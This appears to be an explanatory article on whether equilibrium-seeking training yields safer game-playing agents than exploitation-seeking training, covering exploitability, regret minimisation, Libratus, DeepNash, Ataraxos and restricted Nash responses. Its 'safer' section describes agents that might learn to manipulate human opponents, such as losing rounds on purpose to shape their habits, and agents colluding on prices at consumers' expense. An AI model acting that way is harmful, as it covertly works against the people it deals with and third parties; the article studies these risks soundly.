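# Does equilibrium-seeking training yield safer agents than exploitation-seeking training?

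## Equilibrium, best response and what "safer" means

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Computer scientists use it to build agents (programs that choose actions to raise a numerical score) for card games, auctions, negotiations and, more recently, conversations with people. In equilibrium-seeking training, developers try to produce an agent that no opponent can beat on average. They use exploitation-seeking training when they want the agent to win as much as possible from particular opponents.

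The choice between equilibrium-seeking and exploitation-seeking training affects only the score when a program plays other programs, but it also matters for safety when the program plays people. An agent rewarded for exploiting people's mistakes may learn to cause more of them. An agent trained to be unbeatable has no particular person's mistakes to learn from, though nothing in its training makes it considerate either. One view holds that equilibrium training is therefore safer. Another prefers exploitation within strict limits, and a third holds that the payoffs the designer writes into the game matter more than the training target. No known study trains agents both ways and compares them on people, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from poker, Stratego, Diplomacy, bargaining games, experiments with human players and language models.

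### Games and strategies

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, a tutorial for students, start from rock-paper-scissors, and that game is enough for most of the ideas here. A win pays 1, a loss costs 1 and a draw pays nothing. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row:

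| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not cancel, so the players can gain or lose together. Selling a house is general-sum because both sides usually prefer some deal to no deal, even when they disagree about the price.

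A strategy, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can face. In rock-paper-scissors, "always paper" is a strategy. Uniform play, which chooses each gesture with probability one third, is a mixed strategy because it chooses among actions at random with set probabilities.

Suppose an opponent plays rock 50% of the time, and paper and scissors 25% of the time each. Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it earns an average of 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25 a round. Rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.25. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other players. Uniform play earns the average of the three figures, which is 0.

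But the opponent may change strategy. The average payoff per round from always playing paper is the opponent's share of rocks minus their share of scissors, so it comes out ahead only while the opponent plays rock more often than scissors. If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, always playing paper loses 1 every round. Uniform play cannot lose on average to any opponent, because it wins a third of the time, loses a third and draws a third whatever gesture the opponent shows.

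A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees at least a fixed average payoff, called the value of the game, against any opponent. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0.

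That guarantee is of limited use for winning a tournament. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) gives the example of the first international programming competition in rock-paper-scissors, where the uniform random player came 20th out of 25. It had no weakness to exploit, but its rivals profited from the weak entrants and it did not.

The guarantee does not hold outside two-player zero-sum games. Neller and Lanctot give the example of Monica and Gary, who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. An evening together at the cinema is worth 2 to Monica and 1 to Gary, an evening together at the football is worth 1 to Monica and 2 to Gary, and an evening apart is worth nothing to either. Going to the cinema together is an equilibrium, and so is going to the football together. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each goes to their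 own favourite with probability 2/3. Each then has an expected payoff of only 2/3, less than the 1 they would get by agreeing to the other's favourite. Monica and Gary can also both play equilibrium strategies and get nothing, if she plays her part of the cinema equilibrium and he plays his part of the football one.

The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, and it is bad for both players. In the version in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), two prisoners who both lie to the police serve 2 years each, and two who both confess serve 7 each. If only one confesses, that one serves 1 year and the other serves 8. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, so at equilibrium both serve 7 years. "Trained toward equilibrium" describes an agent quite fully in rock-paper-scissors, but the phrase is rather uninformative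 in a bargaining game until someone specifies which equilibrium is meant and how good it is for the people in it.

### Exploitability

Training rarely lands exactly on an equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of how far off an agent is. The usual one is exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a strategy σ is

exploitability(σ) = [max over τ of U(τ, σ)] − V

where U(τ, σ) is what an opponent earns on average by playing τ against σ, and V is what that opponent would earn if both sides played an equilibrium. In words, as Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, put it, exploitability is the amount a best-responding adversary wins beyond its game value. It is never negative, and an equilibrium strategy scores 0.

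A player's exploitability is the most that any opponent can win from it above the value of the game, which here is 0. Uniform play has exploitability 0. Always-paper has exploitability 1, the worst possible in this game, because an opponent who always plays scissors wins 1 per round. The rock-lover has exploitability 0.25, which is what always-paper earned against it, because no opponent can do better.

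Published figures may not be directly comparable, because some papers report NashConv, the sum of both players' exploitability, while *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026), a study of poker agents, halves that sum to get a figure per player. In games with more than two players or with general-sum payoffs, the same kind of sum adds up what each player could gain by deviating alone. It still measures distance from equilibrium, but it no longer caps what an agent can lose, because an opponent who acts against their own interest can do damage that the sum leaves out.

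The maximum in the formula also has to be estimated in a large game, because nobody can search every possible strategy τ. Researchers instead train attackers and report the most that any of them won. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, had 43 programs from old rock-paper-scissors competitions attack one another, then trained new attackers against each program separately. On average, the existing programs found about 75% of the exploitability that the trained attackers found. Such an estimate is a lower bound, and a stronger attacker may raise it.

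### How each kind of agent learns

The same learning rule can produce either kind of agent. Neller and Lanctot explain the rule through regret, the difference between what an action would have earned and what the chosen action earned. If an agent plays rock against paper, it loses 1. Paper would have drawn, for a regret of 1, and scissors would have won, for a regret of 2. Under regret matching, the agent next picks actions in proportion to their accumulated positive regret, so it plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If it then plays scissors against rock, the total regrets become 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, and the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

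Neller and Lanctot run regret matching for a million rounds against a fixed opponent who plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. The agent's mix varies from round to round, but its average over all rounds approaches the best response, which is to always play paper. When both players use regret matching against each other, their averages converge on the equilibrium, which is to play each gesture a third of the time. The two runs use the same update rule and differ in whether the opponent also learns.

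Self-play, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, is the general form of learning against an opponent that is also learning. Its simplest version, training only against the latest copy, can cycle. If the latest copy plays rock, its successor learns to play paper, the next learns scissors, and the one after that learns rock again. Zhang and colleagues describe several remedies. In fictitious self-play, the agent trains against a sample of all its past versions instead of the newest one. Counterfactual regret minimisation extends regret matching to games with many moves and hidden cards by tracking regrets separately for every situation a player can tell apart. The well-known poker and Stratego programs use methods descended from these ideas.

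Exploitation-seeking training is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and shifts toward the actions that earned more reward. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that once the other players' strategies are fixed, they become part of the environment, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can look for a best response. The developer needs only an opponent to train against, which can be a fixed program, a pool of programs, or a model built from records of play.

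The simplest such model is a count of the opponent's past moves. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent who plays 25 rocks, 60 papers and 15 scissors in 100 rounds. If those counts are treated as probabilities, scissors is the best response, with an expected payoff of 0.35 a round. But an opponent who plays rock, paper, scissors in strict rotation produces even counts, so a model based on them gives no move an advantage, even though each move can be predicted from the previous one. McCracken and Bowling also point out that an opponent who knows that the agent best-responds to past frequencies can work out its next move and beat it.

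The rock-paper-scissors benchmark of Lanctot and colleagues shows how the two kinds of training differ in practice. It gives equal weight to an agent's average winnings against a pool of 43 programs and the most that any one of those programs won from it, in matches of 1,000 rounds. Always-paper lost about 613 a match, since many programs in the pool soon learn to exploit it. An agent trained with regularised Nash dynamics, an equilibrium-seeking method, had average winnings near zero, and the most that any program won from it was between 20 and 40 a match. (Uniform play measured about 9 on that scale because of noise.) A reinforcement learner trained directly against the pool won about 220 a match, but only 120 to 130 when tested on ten programs held out of training. Much of its winnings, but not all, therefore came from knowledge of the particular opponents. Every opponent was a program,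 so the results don't directly measure play against people.

Equilibrium-seeking training often contains exploitation-seeking training. To improve, an equilibrium method has to find a strategy that beats its current one, and the component that does this is a best responder. Zhang and colleagues show this in rock-paper-scissors with a method named double oracle, which reaches an equilibrium by repeatedly adding a best response to the agent's set of strategies. The agent starts with only rock. The best response is paper, so paper joins the set. With rock and paper available, the equilibrium is to play paper, and the best response to that is scissors. Once scissors joins, the equilibrium is to play all three equally often. Nothing beats that, so the process stops.

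Policy-Space Response Oracles, which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends the scheme to complex games by using deep reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses. It outputs a weighted mixture of those responses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more explicit arrangement, Nash-DQN-Exploiter, which trains a second neural network alongside the main agent solely to estimate how a best responder would fare against that agent. A developer who builds an equilibrium agent this way also builds the components of an exploiter, which is one reason to judge the agent people will interact with rather than the name of the algorithm.

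### Four things "safer" can mean

In this literature, "safe" refers narrowly to protecting the agent's own payoff. McCracken and Bowling define a strategy as ε-safe if its expected payoff never falls more than ε below what the player could guarantee itself. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) similarly uses the word for algorithms that do not put the value of the game at risk. People who have to deal with the agent also care about other things, four of which are worth measuring separately.

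**Robustness** concerns how much others can take from the agent, which exploitability measures. It also matters indirectly to people, because an agent that bargains with its owner's money and falls for simple tricks is a danger to its owner.

**Predictability** is how well people can anticipate what the agent will do. The natural test is to have people forecast the agent's next action and score the forecasts. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues ran a version with machines as the forecasters, training a neural network to predict each program in their pool. It was right 100% of the time about a program that always plays rock, and between 48% and 94% of the time about the competition entrants. Against truly uniform play, no forecaster can expect to be right more than a third of the time, so by this test the equilibrium agent is the least predictable and the crudest agent is the most predictable.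 But uniform play is the most predictable in its general pattern, because its long-run frequencies are publicly known and don't depend on what the other player does. An exploiter's behaviour depends on its current model of the opponent, which the opponent usually cannot see.

**Manipulation** is using a person's particular errors or weaknesses to influence them, against their interests or without their knowledge. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes it in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, where a system has an incentive to manipulate if doing so would raise its reward during training. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from that user, and treats shifts in users' beliefs as its measurable sign.

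Even in rock-paper-scissors, people cannot play completely at random, as *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes, so an opponent can study their past matches and profit from their habits. An agent that plays paper against a person who favors rock is exploiting a weakness, but it has not influenced that person. If it learned to lose a few early rounds on purpose so that the person played rock even more, it would be manipulating them. Telling the two apart requires looking at what the agent does to people, because neither its total winnings nor its incentives are enough to show which happened. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* stresses that a system with an incentive to do something will not necessarily do it.

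**Harm to others** includes harm to the agent's counterparts and to third parties outside the game. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, imagine two purchasing agents for different organisations that drift into a price-splitting pattern. Both organisations benefit, but consumers downstream pay more. Such a cartel can be a stable equilibrium, so they penalise exploitability, collusion and harm to outsiders separately when they train language models. Their measures of harm to outsiders include the shortfall from the best achievable total welfare and the share of negotiations that break down.

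Exploitability measures robustness but none of the other three. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) describes it as a bound on the worst possible losses from playing a given policy. Those losses are the agent's own. The formula does not include what a real counterpart loses or how the agent caused that loss.

The gap doesn't show in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, because uniform play earns nothing on average against any opponent. If we add a fourth gesture that loses to the other three and draws with itself, playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each is still an equilibrium strategy, with exploitability 0. But it now also wins 1 per round from any player who keeps using the fourth gesture, without having been trained on that player or anyone like them. Poker has many actions that, like the fourth gesture, lose to equilibrium play.

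## The case for training toward equilibrium

The case for equilibrium training builds on the fact that, in a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can guarantee itself the best possible worst-case result without any information about its opponent. It therefore doesn't need a profile of the opponent and can play one fixed strategy against everyone. For example, an agent that plays rock, paper and scissors each a third of the time wins against someone who keeps making the fourth gesture, without knowing anything about that person.

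### The minimax guarantee

In a simple game, two players each show one side of a penny. The agent wins 3 if both show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and loses 2 if the coins differ. An agent that always shows heads because heads can win more will lose 2 a round to any opponent who notices and shows tails.

Suppose instead that the agent shows heads with probability p. Against heads it earns 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 on average, and against tails it earns −2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 3p. The two are equal at p = 3/8, where both come to −1/8. An agent that shows heads three times in eight therefore loses an average of 1/8 of a point per round whatever the opponent does, and any other value of p would let the opponent make it lose more.

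Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a mix like this. To see why, write U(σ, τ) for the agent's average payoff when it plays σ and the opponent plays τ. Let (σ*, τ*) be an equilibrium, and let v be the agent's payoff there.

1. At equilibrium, the opponent cannot gain by switching. Whatever the opponent fails to gain, the agent fails to lose, so U(σ*, τ) ≥ v for every τ. By playing σ*, the agent averages at least v against anyone.
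2. The agent cannot gain by switching either, so U(σ, τ*) ≤ v for every σ. An opponent who plays τ* holds every possible agent to v or less, which means that no strategy can guarantee more than v.
3. Putting the two together, max over σ of [min over τ of U(σ, τ)] = v = min over τ of [max over σ of U(σ, τ)]. This is the minimax theorem, and σ* is a strategy that achieves the maximum on the left.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a pair of mixed strategies always exists. The first step requires the game to be zero-sum, so the guarantee fails in general-sum games.

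For an agent whose exploitability is ε, the guarantee becomes v − ε. The value v can also be negative, as in the penny game, but it averages out to zero when the players swap sides equally often. For Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, translate this into a win rate. A perfectly unexploitable player would never average below 50%, and would sink that low only against an equally perfect opponent. (The second half is slightly too strong, since always playing rock is a terrible strategy and still breaks even against uniform play.)

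### From the guarantee to safety

An exploitation-seeking agent scores higher with each habit it discovers in an opponent, so its training rewards any behavior that uncovers habits. That can include probing, where the agent makes a slightly losing move to see how a human opponent reacts. If the person's habits can change, training may also reward changing them. In self-play, the agent's only opponent is a copy of itself, and any gain from the copy's quirks disappears once the copy learns to correct them. Self-play therefore never rewards the agent for telling people apart.

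This argument is about probing people, and an equilibrium agent may still probe for hidden information about the game. Perolat and colleagues describe a Stratego game in which their agent, DeepNash, gave up several valuable pieces against a human and so learned where the opponent's strongest pieces were. That information was about the layout of one game and would have been just as useful against anyone else with the same layout.

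A fixed strategy is also much easier to audit. To learn how an exploiter treats anxious customers, an auditor has to test it with anxious customers, and then test it again once its model of them has changed. With a fixed strategy, every recorded game is evidence about the same strategy that people will face after the audit. In any large game, the auditor can still check only a sample of play, and has to examine the probabilities of moves instead of single moves because the agent randomises.

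Attackers can study a fixed strategy as patiently as auditors can, so leaving it fixed is reasonable only if it is hard to exploit. A developer who loses that robustness also loses much of the auditability that comes from keeping the strategy fixed.

An equilibrium agent profits from weak players' mistakes, because in a zero-sum game, a player who chooses an action that is inferior against σ* does worse, and the agent gains what they lose. But it profits only from mistakes people make on their own. It has no incentive to find out which mistakes a particular person is prone to, or to lead them into more. On the definitions used here, the agent profits without manipulating anyone, though the person's losses are just as real.

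Matches against people test the guarantee much better than they test this inference about safety. The researchers counted wins but did not check whether the agent had changed anyone's habits or ask the human players to predict its moves. No exploitation-trained agent played the same people for comparison.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Poker programs have mostly approached equilibrium through counterfactual regret minimisation. It tracks regrets for situations, each defined by the player's own cards, the cards on the table and the betting so far. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes a version that learns from simulated hands against itself. In each hand, one player tries every action at each of its decisions, while the opponent follows its current strategy.

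Here is one update, with invented numbers. The agent holds a pair of nines and faces a bet. Its total regret from earlier simulated hands is 0 for folding, 30 for calling and 10 for raising, so it currently calls with probability 3/4 and raises with probability 1/4. The algorithm plays out all three actions. Folding loses the 100 chips already in the pot, calling wins 20 and raising wins 60. The average result, weighted by the current probabilities, is (3/4 × 20) + (1/4 × 60) = 30. The algorithm then adds each action's result minus 30 to that action's total regret.

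| Action | Old regret | Old probability | Result | Change | New regret | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 0 | 0 | −100 | −130 | −130 | 0 |
| Call | 30 | 3/4 | +20 | −10 | 20 | 1/3 |
| Raise | 10 | 1/4 | +60 | +30 | 40 | 2/3 |

The algorithm uses the weighted average, 30, as the value of reaching this decision when it repeats the calculation at the previous decision in the hand. Then the players swap roles and the algorithm deals another hand.

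As both players' average regret falls, the agent's average strategy approaches the minimax guarantee of v. Suppose that after many hands each player's average regret is at most ε, and let u be the agent's average payoff over those hands. The agent's low regret means that no strategy would have earned it more than u + ε against the opponent's average strategy. Since the best reply to any strategy earns at least v, it follows that u ≥ v − ε. The opponent's low regret means that no opposing strategy would have held the agent's average strategy below u − ε. The agent's average strategy therefore earns at least v − 2ε against any opponent.

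According to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022), the total regret of such algorithms typically grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. The bound on average regret therefore halves each time the number of rounds quadruples, with no human opponent involved in the procedure.

### Libratus and its builders' reasons

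Brown and Sandholm used this method in Libratus, which in January 2017 played 120,000 hands against four professionals who specialised in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets) and beat each of the four individually.

The full game has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to store, so Libratus computed a "blueprint" strategy for a simplified game with fewer bet sizes and similar hands grouped together. When a hand reached its later rounds, the program solved the rest of the hand again in finer detail.

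In that second calculation, earlier programs assumed that the opponent was following the blueprint, so an opponent could take advantage by playing differently. Brown and Sandholm measured the effect in poker variants small enough for exact calculation. In one, re-solving with the assumption raised exploitability from 41 to 397 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Their "safe" method, which ensures that the opponent does no better than under the blueprint, whatever cards they hold, lowered it to 10. In a smaller variant, the riskier method did better, with an exploitability of 6 compared with 23 for the safe method. So an assumption about the opponent can help, but it is hard to predict how much harm it will do when it is wrong.

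The builders gave the same reason for not modeling the program's human opponents. Earlier programs that learned during a match usually looked for opponents' mistakes, such as folding too often, and exploited them. Brown and Sandholm object that "trying to exploit the opponent opens up oneself to being exploited", except with a conservative family of methods. Sandholm adds in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* that exploitation ties a strategy to one opponent, while improvements to an agent's own play work against all opponents. Sandholm and Brown said in a public online Q&A that the program kept no statistics on its opponents and never looked at their cards, even when the players had to reveal them.

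Libratus did learn from the professionals in another way, by analysing every night which bet sizes they had used most and computing better responses to them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* quotes Sandholm as saying that it patched the top three holes each night. He told Fortune (2017) that "we are learning to patch our own strategy" instead of to exploit the opponent.

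Libratus slightly blurs the line between seeking equilibrium and exploiting opponents. Some of its patches assumed that the opponent would keep using a particular bet size, which Brown and Sandholm concede could be called exploitative. Libratus used those patches only against players who bet that way most of the time, and they say it avoided exploitation "to a first approximation". Its strategy was also not fixed, so an auditor who examined it on the first day would have had to examine it again every morning.

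All of these reasons are about winning. The builders wanted an agent that strong players could not exploit. Others can infer from the design that it also benefits the agent's opponents.

In 2019, Brown and Sandholm published a successor, Pluribus, for poker with more than two players. The minimax guarantee does not cover that game, because two players' choices can combine to hurt a third who is following an equilibrium. Pluribus's strong play is evidence that the method can work where the guarantee does not hold. The guarantee also may not cover the uses that Sandholm proposes for Libratus's algorithms, which include negotiation, business strategy and political campaigns, since most negotiations are not zero-sum.

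### Regularised self-play: DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, and the game has about 10^535 possible states. That is too many for counterfactual regret minimisation, which keeps a table of regrets for every situation. Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind instead trained a neural network to play the game, using a method called Regularised Nash Dynamics.

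Training toward equilibrium addresses the cycling that can occur in plain self-play. In matching pennies with equal stakes, the first player wins 1 if the coins match and the second wins 1 if they differ. Under plain self-play, the players' strategies can keep circling the equilibrium without reaching it.

Regularised Nash Dynamics slows the chase by charging each player for straying from a reference strategy. If the player chooses action a and the opponent chooses b, the modified reward is

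r − η log[π(a) / π_ref(a)] + η log[π′(b) / π′_ref(b)]

where r is the ordinary reward, π and π′ are the two players' current strategies, π_ref and π′_ref are their reference strategies, and η sets the size of the charge. Each player receives what the other pays, so the modified game is still zero-sum.

The players then learn in the modified game by raising the probability of any action that earns more than their current average. The penalty for departing from the reference makes them settle at a single stable point instead of circling. That point is not yet an equilibrium of the original game, because the penalty still biases it toward the reference, so it becomes the new reference and the process repeats.

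Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately bad start, in which both players' references show heads 99.9% of the time and η is 0.2. After the first cycle, the first player shows heads 89.6% of the time and the second 26.3%. Continuing the calculation gives about 47% and 39% after the second cycle, and 48% and 50% after the third, close to the equilibrium of 50% for both. A larger η makes each cycle settle faster but leaves the result closer to the old reference, so the method may need more cycles.

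DeepNash applies the same steps with a neural network and then removes very unlikely moves, most of which are errors. The DeepMind team did not have it explicitly estimate the opponent's hidden pieces, because such an estimate would be of little use early in a game, when almost nothing has been revealed. Omitting that estimate would not by itself prevent an agent from modelling a player's habits. DeepNash's training included no particular opponents because it used self-play.

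DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs, none of which it had trained against. This is good evidence that an agent can benefit from its opponents' mistakes without searching for them. In April 2022 it also won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the website Gravon, which put it third in the site's rankings.

DeepNash's record against human players on Gravon is weaker evidence than it looks. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), which presents a rival program, points out that most strong players had left Gravon by the time DeepNash played there. The remaining opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and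 lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who played it won.

### Ataraxos against a player who could adapt

The rival program, Ataraxos, is the best test so far of a fixed self-play strategy against a skilled human. Like DeepNash's developers, Sokota and colleagues penalize the network for straying from a reference strategy. DeepNash keeps the size of the penalty fixed and repeatedly updates the reference, whereas Ataraxos, when learning to choose moves, keeps the reference fixed at near-random play and gradually reduces the penalty.

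The main innovation is to match the size of each learning step to the strength of the charge. Both are large early in training, so the agent improves quickly while the charge reduces the cycling. Both are small later, so the agent can refine its play without drifting back into cycles. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the charge too quickly, the agent improved fast at first but lost its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit. The final training run took a week on 16 processors. Together with the belief network described next, it cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

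Ataraxos also runs a search during the game. A second neural network, the belief network, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from the moves so far. The program samples many possible layouts from those predictions, plays each candidate move forward for up to 40 moves with copies of itself on both sides, and averages its estimates of how good the resulting positions are. It then shifts its move probabilities slightly toward the better candidates and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. This takes a little over a second.

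The belief network is in one sense a model of the opponent, which complicates the claim that such agents don't have one. But it learned only from Ataraxos's games against itself. Whoever is actually playing, it estimates which pieces another copy of Ataraxos would be likely to have after the same moves, and it stores nothing about a person between games.

The adjustment has to be small. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the final choice close to the trained strategy, Ataraxos's rating fell to 1,733 from 2,218, below the 2,095 it scored without search. They explain that the search had fitted to quirks of Ataraxos's own play that other opponents don't share. An agent that optimizes too strongly against its model of the opponent can play much worse, even when that model is a copy of itself.

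In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and is by most measures the most successful Stratego player ever. The researchers told him the program would not adapt to him, so he could have exploited any weakness he found for the rest of the series. They spread the games out so that he could prepare, and paid him $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a fixed fee. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the public archive of the games, reports that Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had worked on DeepNash, considered the arrangement a large handicap for the program.

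Ataraxos scored 85% in the 20-game series, counting each draw as half a win. A perfect equilibrium strategy guarantees only 50%, so the other 35 percentage points came from errors by a world champion whom the program had never studied. The series is strong evidence that an expert could not find a usable weakness in 20 games, but it cannot show that no weakness exists. Specially trained attackers have beaten self-play agents in other games.

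Niemeijer had more time with a version for Barrage Stratego, a shorter game with eight pieces a side. He first played 50 games against the network without search and lost 26 to 21, with 3 draws. He then played 50 against the version with search. It used the same starting layouts and a similar style, but his experience did not make up for the stronger opponent, and he lost 31 to 14, with 5 draws.

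Visitors to the 2025 Stratego World Championship also played 40 demonstration games against the main program and won 2. *Nature* published the work in September 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

Players who faced Ataraxos found its pieces unusually hard to read. They also noticed that it stalled and pestered them when it was losing, which some considered rude. Training had rewarded the program only for results, and its low exploitability did not make it pleasant to play.

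### The same strategy against weaker players

The Stratego matches provide little evidence about ordinary players. A newer agent has played many more of them at Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players move armies across a partly hidden map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained the agent only against its current self, with a reward for winning and a bonus for varied play. It is a looser example of equilibrium-seeking training than DeepNash or Ataraxos, because the method has no separate mechanism to steer it to an equilibrium.

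They then left the network unchanged for two months on the game's public ladder, where it ranked first in all ten weekly standings. Its record against the two highest-rated humans, including a few games played later, was 189 wins to 67 and 32 to 18. The people it met on the ladder ranged widely in skill:

| Opponent's rating | Games | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or above | 158 | 69.6% |
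| 90–99 | 330 | 79.7% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 84.3% |
| Below 80 | 346 | 88.4% |

The agent could respond to what it saw within a game, but it had no information from earlier games or about who was playing. It won more often against weaker players because they played worse against the same strategy.

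## The case for exploiting opponents within limits

Equilibrium agents profit from weak opponents, but they often win only a small part of what they could. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) gives an extreme example from two-player limit Texas hold'em. A60, one of the paper's test programs, plays so badly that a strategy tailored to it won 2.17 small bets per hand (a small bet is the fixed bet size in the first two betting rounds). A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. The paper's near-equilibrium program won 0.093 small bets per hand from A60.

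Researchers who build opponent models see that gap as the main argument against pure equilibrium play. In *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sun (2016) argue that if an opponent has played rock a thousand times in a row, an agent should play paper more than a third of the time. They add that equilibrium play has no compelling justification outside two-player zero-sum games.

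Exploitation is risky because the agent's model of its opponent may be wrong. Ganzfried and Sun note that the opponent may improve, or may have looked cautious only because of a run of bad cards. The opponent may also play cautiously on purpose, wait for the agent to adjust, and then punish the adjustment. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, concedes that opponent modelling has so far had quite limited success in games with hidden information. Supporters of opponent modelling argue that a designer can limit the losses from a wrong model and keep much of the gain from a right one.

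### The restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues proposed a way to do this called the restricted Nash response. The designer assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p, and otherwise plays whatever does the agent most harm. The agent cannot tell which of the two it is facing. Solving this modified game gives a strategy σ that maximises

p × U(σ, model) + (1 − p) × [v − exploitability(σ)]

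where U(σ, model) is the agent's average payoff if the model is right, and v is the value of the original game. At p = 0 the agent plays an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it plays a best response to the model.

Against the earlier opponent who plays rock half the time, three strategies matter:

| Strategy | Average gain if the model is right | Average loss against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
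| Each gesture 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Always paper | 1/4 | 1 |

The middle strategy is uniform play with all the scissors replaced by paper. It scores p/6 − (1 − p)/3 in the modified game, which is positive only when p is above 2/3, so the agent should play uniformly below that threshold and switch to the middle strategy above it. Always playing paper scores p/4 − (1 − p), which is higher than the middle strategy's score when p is above 8/9, so the agent should then play only paper.

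Plotting the gain against the possible loss gives a trade-off curve. In this game, an agent that accepts a possible loss of 1/3 gains 1/6, which is two-thirds of the most it could win from this opponent. To gain the remaining 1/12, it must accept a further possible loss of 2/3. The agent therefore gains four times as much per unit of possible loss in the first step as in the second.

A simpler compromise is to choose at random each round between always-paper and uniform play, but this gains less for the same risk. If the agent chooses always-paper a third of the time, it again risks 1/3 but gains only 1/12, half of what the restricted response gains. The gain is smaller because the agent still uses uniform play in two-thirds of rounds, and uniform play includes scissors, which loses to this opponent.

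Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy that is as exploitable as a restricted Nash response, or less so, can do better against the opponent model. If one did, it would score higher in the formula above, so the restricted response would not have been the solution.

In poker, they built each model from about 5 million hands of an opponent's play, by counting how often it took each action in each type of situation. They computed a full best response to each of seven programs, and then a restricted response with p set so that exploitability came out near 100. They played all of these against the seven programs and a near-equilibrium one. The table shows the strategies built to beat A60, in thousandths of a small bet per hand:

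| Strategy | Against A60 | Against PsOpti4, a stronger program | Average over all eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −442 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −17 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 36 | 56 |

The best response does very badly against everyone except A60. The restricted response has a better average than the near-equilibrium program, but only because of its result against A60. Against the other seven opponents, it averaged about 7, compared with 51 for the near-equilibrium program, so the restriction reduces the harm from a wrong opponent model but doesn't eliminate it.

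Restricted responses to less peculiar programs carried over better to other opponents. Two of the opponents, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, while the best response to S1239 itself won 106. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, and the restricted response to S1239 won 111, so small errors in the opponent model mattered much less with restricted responses.

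Johanson and colleagues also gave an agent four of these responses and let it learn during a match which one won the most. Against two competition programs not used in training, the agent with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program did. An agent given full best responses instead did poorly. This is probably their most useful result, because an agent will rarely have an exact model of its next opponent.

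However, p does not limit losses. Ganzfried and Sun mention 0.95 and 0.99 as typical values, and in rock-paper-scissors either value leads to always playing paper, which is maximally exploitable. The designer has to calculate exploitability separately. Johanson and colleagues could calculate it only in a simplified version of hold'em, and they warn that the figures may differ in the full game.

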